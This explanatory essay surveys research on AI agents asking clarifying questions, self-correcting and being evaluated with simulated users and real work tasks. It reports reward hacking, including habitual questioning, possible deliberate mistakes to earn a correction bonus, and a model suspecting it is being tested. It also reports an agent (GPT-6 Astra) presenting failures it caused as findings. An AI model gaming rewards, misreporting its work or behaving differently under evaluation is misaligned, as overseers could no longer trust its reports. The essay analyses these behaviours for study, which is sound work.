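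The lack of a written plan doesn't show that a model didn't plan either, since a reasoning model may plan while it reasons and never write out a separate plan. A more direct test would change one step of the agent's plan, keep everything else the same, and check whether its actions changed to match.

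## Can these abilities be taught, and do the gains carry over?

Researchers can test how general an ability is by checking whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another, which they call transfer. For example, an agent that has practised on hundreds of delivery schedules may learn only to ask for a driver's finishing time, which won't help it with a hospital rota. If it does ask better questions about the rota, it must have learned more than the format of delivery schedules.

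Most of the studies below use reinforcement learning with an automatic score. The model attempts a task several times, and a program or another language model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers don't need to write ideal answers with this method, but they must decide what to reward, and the model may learn any behaviour that scores well, like the model in ProactiveBench that kept making suggestions instead of answering.

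### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench's planted gaps to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Each question that hit a gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question cost 0.1. At the end, the agent also earned the share of the gaps it had found. If a task has four gaps and the agent finds three of them with five questions, it earns:

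3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45

The table shows the Ask-F1 scores that Trinh and colleagues report.

| Tested on | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Training on the other kind of task produced a little under half the gain of training on the same kind.

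The agents also solved more tasks of the kind they had practised. The share solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 11% to 24% for databases and from 1% to 7% for software. Solving a task earned no points in training, so the agents probably improved because they asked better questions. Each test had only 30 tasks, so 24% is about seven tasks and 7% is about two. The paper doesn't give pass rates for agents tested on the other kind of task, so it is unclear how many more of those they solved.

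### Did it learn to detect uncertainty?

In *HiL-Bench*, a summary on Scale AI's website, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the transfer their most important finding. They conclude that the model learned "to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it" rather than learning rules about databases or software.

The transfer shows that the model learned more than which database terms tend to lack a definition. But the two kinds of task differ mainly in subject, and they share a harness, a question tool and the same types of gap. The model could therefore have learned that these tasks always hide several facts, and that the tool responds to narrow questions about exact values. Knowing this would raise its score on both kinds of task even if it were no better at recognising what it doesn't know.

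The reward also tolerates a lot of poor questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one is worth 0.3 points for the question and 0.25 for the larger share found, or 0.55 in total. A question with probability p of finding a new gap therefore pays on average when:

0.55 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above about 15%, so an agent can gain even if five out of six questions are irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues report that the trained agents' precision rose along with their recall, so the agents didn't simply ask more. The reward also partly justifies the word "unresolvable", because a question about something the agent could have looked up counts as irrelevant and loses points.

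Every training task had something missing, so a stronger test would give the trained agent complete tasks and count its questions. Another test would use gaps designed by someone else, such as the relevant facts and their harmless counterparts in Ask2Decide. If the agent asked about the relevant facts much more often than the harmless ones, the difference would be hard to explain as a habit learned from HiL-Bench.

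Trinh and colleagues have released 200 of the 300 tasks, so other developers can practise on the same kind of gap. Their leaderboard doesn't show whether such practice explains part of the rise in pass rates since April.

### Training with a checklist

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Their benchmark, AskBench, starts from exam-style questions with known answers. A language model either removes details that the answer depends on or adds confident false statements, then writes a checklist of what it changed. Another language model plays the user, reveals only what the tested model asks about, and grades the final answer. The benchmark has 400 test dialogues with missing details and 400 with false statements.

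During training, the model gained 1 point for a question that covered the whole checklist, gained 0.8 for one that covered part of it, and lost 0.8 for one that covered none of it. It lost 2 points for answering too early. It gained 1 point for a correct final answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. The researchers trained one version on missing information and another on false statements.

| Test | Original model | Trained on missing information | Trained on false statements |
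|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information: right answers | 33.2% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Missing information: dialogues with a needless question | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| False statements: right answers | 44.3% | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| False statements: dialogues with a needless question | 0.8% | 21.0% | 46.3% |
| Complete mathematics problems | 76.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Complete medical exam questions | 65.3% | 93.6% | 99.2% |
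| Complete graduate science questions | 30.9% | 49.7% | 78.1% |
| Clear requests answered without a question | 100% | 62.5% | 50.0% |

Each version improved on both types of dialogue, so the training carried over from one to the other. Accuracy on problems with nothing missing mostly rose as well, and the only fall in the table is from 76% to 72% in mathematics.

Some of the gains are too large to accept without further checks. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 99.2% on medical questions, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 94.3% on the same test. Better questioning can't explain that result, because the test questions were complete and the model answered them in a single reply. The training data included other medical exam questions, which may explain part of the medical gain but is unlikely to explain the gain in science. The language model that scored the training attempts also graded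 these tests, so the trained versions may have learned to write answers that it accepts even if they are wrong. Using a program to compare the chosen options with the answer key would show whether the scores are accurate.

The training made both versions of the model ask more needless questions and answer fewer clear requests directly. The last row of the table comes from an outside set of requests called IN3. All the published rates for its clear requests are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that there were only eight of them, so the fall to 50% may mean four extra questions. But needless questions also increased in the 400 dialogues about false statements. As in HiL-Bench, the training material consisted of flawed requests, so the model had no practice at recognising a sound one.

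Training a model to ask for clarification doesn't have to make it ask unnecessary questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) used its *CIGAsk* method to train a model of the same size on questions about tables, then tested it on two outside sets of ordinary factual questions. The model asked for clarification in only 5.6% and 9.4% of cases, far less often than on ambiguous questions about tables. When it had to answer directly, it scored slightly higher than the original model on both sets. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also rewarded questions that affect the task and that a user could realistically answer. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, but the test covered only software tasks with a single round of questions.

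### From invented planning problems to real benchmarks

Planning problems suit this kind of training because a program can generate them in large numbers, each with its own list of checks. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated more than 30 types of problem, including exam timetables, nurses' rosters and evacuation plans. (PlanningBench is unrelated to PlanBench and PLAN-BENCH.) Every problem includes all the information needed to solve it, so the training doesn't involve asking questions. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of these problems and another copy on a similar number written by people.

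| Outside benchmark | Before training | Trained on problems written by people | Trained on generated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, all constraints met | 28.9% | 33.9% | 46.9% |
| ChinaTravel, all constraints met | 50.9% | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| Collie, writing under constraints | 38.3% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Multi-Challenge, long conversations | 29.2% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Inverse IFEval, unusual instructions | 48.7% | 50.0% | 51.1% |

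PlanningBench includes travel problems, such as planning a three-day trip or a family itinerary within a budget, so the travel results may not show transfer to new tasks. Training without these problems would show how much of the gain depends on them. The Collie result is better evidence of a general improvement, because writing a text that meets a set of constraints has little in common with scheduling nurses except the need to satisfy every condition at once.

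An early batch of about 1,000 generated problems brought no clear improvement and made the model worse at following instructions. Zhao, Xu and colleagues suspect that those problems accepted too many different answers. If a plan that satisfies most of the checks earns most of the points, the reward does little to teach the model to satisfy them all. They therefore came to prefer problems with one clearly best solution. In a later comparison, training on such problems raised the average score on the last three benchmarks in the table by 7.1 points, while training on looser problems raised it by 0.8. The method was the same and the amount of data was similar, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the 7.1-point gain.

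### Why copying corrections was not enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed why a simple way to teach self-correction, training a model to imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, didn't work well. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on 500 mathematics problems. Their own method is called SCoRe.

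| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

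Imitation failed in two ways. First, the examples contained mistakes the model made before training, but the trained model made different ones, so it got better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the model could learn to leave its answer unchanged, as it did in the fourth row. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too, because a model that gives its best answer first and then repeats it gets as much reward as one that has learned to correct itself.

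SCoRe trains in two stages to avoid this. The first stage rewards the second answer while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with a matching penalty for the reverse.

The trained model gained 4.4 points from its second look, where the original had lost 11.2. It mostly learned when to leave an answer alone, since 14.4 points of that 15.6-point difference came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The harm rate fell from 30% to 2%, while the recovery rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Adding corrections also worked better than voting alone. With 32 solutions per problem, voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and using half of those solutions for corrections before voting raised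 it by 10.5.

Kumar and colleagues also trained an older Gemini model on one set of short programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, revising its answers raised the model's HumanEval score by 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 before training. The gain carried over to new problems, but these were also short programming problems.

Evidence of wider transfer is still limited. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes two successors from 2025: S²R, which trains checking and correcting separately, and ReVISE, which teaches a model to check its own answers. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues trained small models on both failed and successful attempts, so that they learned to return to the last step from which a solution was still possible. This raised the share of Blocksworld problems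 solved by 13 percentage points compared with training on correct solutions alone. The training problems took at most 16 actions and the test problems up to 42, so the skill carried over to longer plans. But the researchers trained a separate model for each type of puzzle, so they did not test transfer between types.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tested agents in changed surroundings after training them to reflect on their own actions. All the agents did worse than in familiar surroundings, but the training recovered a substantial part of the loss. Reflection helped most when the available tools had changed. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports preliminary gains in unfamiliar environments for a related skill, learning from earlier tasks in a series. The training that shrank Llama's blind spot also worked in mathematics, although most of the training examples were on other subjects.

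### Earning the reward without the ability

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward through an unintended shortcut without learning the desired behaviour. Asking questions out of habit is one such shortcut, and tasks with no missing information expose it. A finer check compares the number of questions a model asks with the number it needs. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) did this in dialogues where a model has to work out which object somebody means. When three questions were needed, a model trained with one reinforcement-learning method answered after exactly three in only 34.2% of cases, compared with 66.7% for imitation. The average reward alone would have hidden this failure, because it was nearly the same for both methods. In one run with another method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training dialogues.

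A reward for correction creates a different temptation, which is to make a mistake on purpose and then fix it. SCoRe's second stage shows how this could happen. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let α be the size of the bonus:

reward = first answer + second answer + α × (second answer − first answer)

Two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1, so a model can score more by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. They also penalise the model for drifting from a reference version, which discourages this. Deliberate mistakes would make first answers less accurate. In mathematics, first answers improved from 52.6% to 60.0% right, close to the 61.8% of a version trained only on single answers. In programming, they slipped from 53.7% to 52.4%, or about two problems. Neither result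 suggests that the model often made deliberate mistakes.

A model may also adapt to the simulated user it trains with. HiL-Bench's question tool reveals at most one fact per question and rejects broad questions, while AskBench gives its highest reward to a question that covers the whole checklist. A model trained on one could therefore learn a style of asking that fails on the other. Testing it on both benchmarks would show whether this happens.

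Zhao, Fang and Cheng also tried a different language model as the judge. Their trained model still beat the original by 0.645 to 0.424 on a combined score, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on one judge. But when three judges reviewed the same 50 dialogues, they agreed on the final answer at least 96% of the time and on the credit for earlier questions only 60% to 80% of the time. That credit, which trains the model in what to ask, is therefore the least reliable part of the reward.

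*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which rewards for good behaviour kept rising while accuracy fell, a problem that only a test on separate problems revealed. Its remedy is to reward the behaviour only when the final answer is right. An agent could then no longer earn rewards for sensible-looking questions that didn't help it reach the right answer, but it could still ask a few questions, ignore the replies and guess correctly. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests, without testing the idea, that models learn such shortcuts in science problems because the reward depends only on the final answer. The remedy in *What Broke & Why* therefore works best on tasks like those in HiL-Bench, where an agent can rarely guess the missing facts.

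## Do the scores predict behaviour with real people and real work?

A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well on the wholesaler's deliveries next week. The result can fail to carry over at any of four steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

| The result should hold for | In the delivery example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New items | The agent also handles schedules that weren't in the test. | Fresh tasks of the same kind, written after the model's training ended |
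| New kinds of task | The agent also asks about a missing fact in a hospital rota. | Tests that other researchers built, with other subjects and other kinds of gap |
| Real users | The agent still learns the finishing time from a wholesaler who answers vaguely. | The same tasks with people in place of simulated users |
| Ordinary use | The agent behaves the same way on a working day, when nobody is testing it. | A random sample of real jobs, checked for missing facts whether or not anyone complained |

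Scores can drop at the first two steps even when no people are involved, as they did on StepBench's newest procedures and when Gemini 3.1 Pro had to plan from pictures. Gains from training also tend to carry over only partly.

### People in place of simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well simulated users stand in for people. They used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order, while following the company's policies. A program grades the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. They kept the agent and the grading the same but had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other. They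 compared these conversations with those of 31 simulated customers.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Giving everything at the start matters most for tests of whether agents ask for missing information, because an agent that receives the order number in the first message never has to ask for it.

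Zhou and colleagues summarise the likeness in an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores, four of which compare how often people and simulated customers do certain things, such as using polite phrases. If M is the simulated rate and H the human rate, the score for one habit is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If 20% of people's messages and 60% of a simulated customer's messages contained a polite phrase, the score would be 100 × 40/80, or 50. Equal rates would score 100. The other two parts of the index compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent. The table shows most of the parts for four of the simulated customers.

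| Customer | Style | Sharing information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Gap in success rates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

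DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index of all 31. UserLM-8B did worse than the general models, although its developers had trained it specifically to imitate users.

For someone who only wants an accurate benchmark score, the gap in success rates matters more than the index of overall likeness to people. This gap is the average difference between the agent's success rate with the simulated customer and its success rate with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. GPT-4o's style as a simulated customer was very unlike a person's, but its gap was 0.096, close to the 0.081 gap between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index than GPT-4o, but its gap was almost twice as large. Choosing a simulated customer by its overall likeness could therefore make the scores less accurate.

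Simulated customers also overrated the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings were too high by 55% of the rating scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 18% for its overall quality. τ-bench's own pass-or-fail check was largely unrelated to people's ratings. An agent gets the same mark whether it completes a request or correctly explains why company policy forbids it, but a customer may feel very differently about the two outcomes.

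### Which tasks and which people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the size and direction of the error depend on the task. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these tasks with the same agent.

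The success rate with simulated customers averages 50% across the six levels by design. With American participants it was 45.2%. The averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. On tasks where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Where it had passed three simulated runs out of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time instead of 60%.

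Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵). If researchers pick tasks because the agent failed them five times, it will do better on some of them at the next attempt, whoever plays the customer. This selection effect can't easily explain the drop on the moderate tasks, but with three tasks at each level, a single unusual task could account for much of that drop.

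The model playing the customer also affected the results. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Differences of that size could change the ranking of models with close scores, so anyone publishing a score should name the model that played the customer. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer model was more capable or had seen the tasks in training.

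Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated customer also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success rates between the dialects was almost 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

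Simulated users can be improved. Zhou and colleagues report that Dou and colleagues (2025) found that simulated users with profiles matched human evaluations better. In Ask2Decide, a calibrated simulated operator gave replies closer to real ones than an ordinary simulated operator did.

In both τ-bench studies, however, the human participants played customers from written instructions, so the researchers had decided what each customer wanted and supplied the details. A real customer may not know the order number, or may not have decided between a refund and a replacement. The studies test how people pass on information they have, but not how an agent copes with a user who doesn't have it.

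### Vague, mistaken and unwilling users

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes simulated users whose replies don't answer the question. It has 1,020 ambiguous requests, 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity, and continues each one with six types of simulated user, making 6,120 dialogues. The examples below apply the six types to the missing finishing time.

| Type of user | Reply to "When does the third driver finish?" | What the agent should generally do |
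|---|---|---|
| Precise | "At six." | Answer |
| Vague | "Fairly late, I think." | Ask again |
| Off the subject | "That van needs new tyres." | Ask again |
| Contradictory | "At six. Actually, she only works mornings." | Ask again |
| Factually wrong | "At six, like the other two", when the staff file has them finishing at four | Ask again |
| Refusing | "Just get on with it." | Answer |

An agent should stop asking once it has every required fact and none of them conflict. At each turn, the benchmark compares the model's decision to ask or answer with a reference decision. The ten models that Luo and colleagues tested tended to answer too early, and they did worse as the dialogues got longer. An agent may therefore ask a sensible first question but then accept a vague reply, such as "fairly late" when it needs a specific time.

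The scoring has two weaknesses. Four of the six user types generally call for another question, so a model that never stopped asking would do well with most users. The models also have only two choices and can't decline. Going ahead after the user refuses to answer is reasonable for a film recommendation, but the delivery agent would do better to schedule the other nineteen stops and leave the fish unassigned.

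Language models produced most of the requests and all the user types, and two people checked the requests. The dialogues can show how a model handles a vague reply, but not how often real users give one.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read short medical scenarios, then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

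| | Models alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain this result.

When the models were tested alone, they received the whole scenario. The participants had the same text but had to decide what to tell the model. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. Someone without medical training may not realise that a stiff neck matters when they have a headache, so the model has to ask about it.

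Information was also lost after the model replied. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but many participants left that condition out of their final answers. To fix this, the model would have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most or check that the user had understood, because asking better questions wouldn't solve this part of the problem.

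When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so a test using them would have predicted a much better result than real people achieved. All three chatbots date from 2024, and current ones may ask more questions and explain themselves better. The real participants also weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms could describe them more fully or be too frightened to do so.

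### Epoch AI's own work

Researchers can also test agents on work that somebody needs. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and the score is the share that the agent's work meets. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

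Hong and colleagues consider a score of 65% a failed task, because a manager would reject or revise the work. The score also doesn't mean that the agents were 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. The agents did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgement.

One failure combined poor planning with poor self-critique. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own output limit had caused them. A check for overclaiming would probably have missed the mistake, because the report would have matched the record of Astra's actions.

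Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but on Epoch AI's own tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

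The October results differed from the index in a different way. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 scored lower, at 166, but the two models tied on the work tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the index by November.

These comparisons don't show that benchmarks are useless for predicting real work. When two models have nearly the same index, any difference between them on real tasks comes from something the index misses, so comparing them is the hardest test of the index. It might still correctly predict that a leading model will do better than one two years older. The comparisons also use so few tasks that one or two can change an average a lot.

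In the November research tasks, the models also behaved in ways consistent with the controlled studies of self-critique. They relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. As in the question-answering tests, the cause may be poor judgement more than favouritism, since a model that can't recognise a clear chart has no basis for choosing the designer's version over its own.

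Epoch AI's average also leaves out work that the models can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If researchers keep removing tasks once models can do them, the average can stay flat while agents take over more of the work.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, including architecture, video, audio and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The score is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

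The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with stronger models, so the July figure probably understates what agents can do now.

The Remote Labor Index score counts only finished projects that a client could accept, whereas Epoch AI's score gives credit for each requirement met. An agent could meet most of the requirements on every project and still score zero on the Remote Labor Index. Neither score shows whether an agent failed because it misread the request, planned badly or didn't notice its own mistakes.

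### Counting questions in ordinary use

A developer can count how often a deployed agent stops to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In the HiL-Bench experiments on commercial harnesses, Claude Code seldom asked. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic compared the agent's questions with users' interruptions, while HiL-Bench compares them with the number of missing facts.

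Logs rarely record how often an important fact was missing. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs for the wholesaler and asks a question in 80 of them. Someone reads every job and finds that 300 lacked an important fact and the agent asked about it in 60 of those. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/300, or 20%. Someone who saw only the 80 questions in the log couldn't tell whether the agent was careful or missed most of the gaps.

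*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* provides the closest evidence so far. It identified real queries that lacked critical information and found that models rarely asked for it. The study tested models on stored queries, so its results show how models respond to real requests but not how they behave in conversation with the users who wrote them.

Users also adapt. A wholesaler who has had two bad schedules may start writing out every finishing time, or stop using the agent for the fish. The log would then show fewer missing facts and fewer failures, even though the agent hadn't improved.

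### Tests that a model has seen

A model's training text may include the test itself. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their agent partly because it was released a month before τ-bench and so couldn't have trained on it.

This problem can raise or lower the score in a test of whether a model asks for missing information. A model may remember the missing fact and finish the task without asking for it, or remember only that the task has a gap and ask the right question without having noticed the gap itself. Testers could check for the first case by running a new model without the question tool, since it should fail nearly every HiL-Bench task unless it remembers the missing facts. They could check for the second by giving the model the complete version of the same task and seeing whether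 it still asks about the fact that is usually missing.

### Gaps that look planted

Gaps that researchers create may also look different from natural ones. People leave out what they take for granted, so their requests often seem complete. Deleting a sentence from a task can leave an obvious gap, and a test with several gaps in every task is very unlike what most users write.

Some ordinary benchmarks have unplanned gaps in their instructions. Epoch AI (2025) analysed OSWorld, a test of how well agents use a computer, and found that success often depends on how the agent interprets an ambiguous instruction. These gaps are more natural than deliberate ones, but if the grader accepts only one interpretation, the score partly measures how well the agent guesses what the designers meant.

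### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and then reject the idea, or accept it and behave no differently, so that figure alone doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed. The tests concerned alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A delivery schedule with a missing finishing time may arouse much less suspicion. If the model suspected a test nearly as often during ordinary work, the suspicion would barely distinguish tests from real use.

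Still, the effect of suspicion is hard to measure when the model mentions a test in 96% of runs. Only four runs in a hundred are left to compare with the rest, and those four probably differ in other ways too. A better experiment would change the clues, for example by replacing an invented company with realistic records, and check whether the agent asks more or fewer questions.

The direction of the error isn't obvious either. An agent that suspects a test might search harder for a hidden gap and ask more questions than it would at work. Or it might conclude that nobody is there to answer and make an assumption instead.

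### What only a controlled test can show

Despite these problems, researchers still have reason to plant gaps rather than only watch agents at work, because field data rarely reveal causes. Suppose the share of jobs in which an agent asks a question falls from 10% to 5% after an update. The new version may be better at finding facts in the files, or worse at noticing when facts are missing. Users may have started writing fuller requests, or the developer may have changed the harness, which affected asking rates more than the choice of model did in AM-BENCH.

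A controlled test can separate these explanations. If both versions of the agent get the same requests and run in the same harness, a difference between them can't come from the users or the surrounding software. Adding a complete version of each request shows whether the new agent asks fewer questions because it has become more selective. Logs of ordinary use don't allow this comparison because they don't include the same job with and without the missing fact.

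Researchers can also keep some of this control when they study real use. A developer could give a random half of its users an agent that may ask questions after it has started work, then compare how often each half has to correct the result. Bean and colleagues' study has the same strength, because they chose at random who could consult a chatbot.

Controlled tests can't supply the rates at which problems occur in ordinary work, so an estimate of the harm needs both kinds of evidence:

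share of jobs that go wrong = share with a missing fact × chance that the agent doesn't ask × chance that its assumption is wrong

Suppose 30% of a sample of the wholesaler's real requests lack an important fact. In a test, the agent fails to ask about such gaps 80% of the time, and its assumptions are then wrong half the time. About 12% of jobs would go wrong for this reason. If the agent asked more often in the test because the gaps looked planted, and failed to ask only 40% of the time, the estimate would be 6%. But the agent would still fail to ask 80% of the time in real work, so the wholesaler would get twice as many bad schedules as expected.
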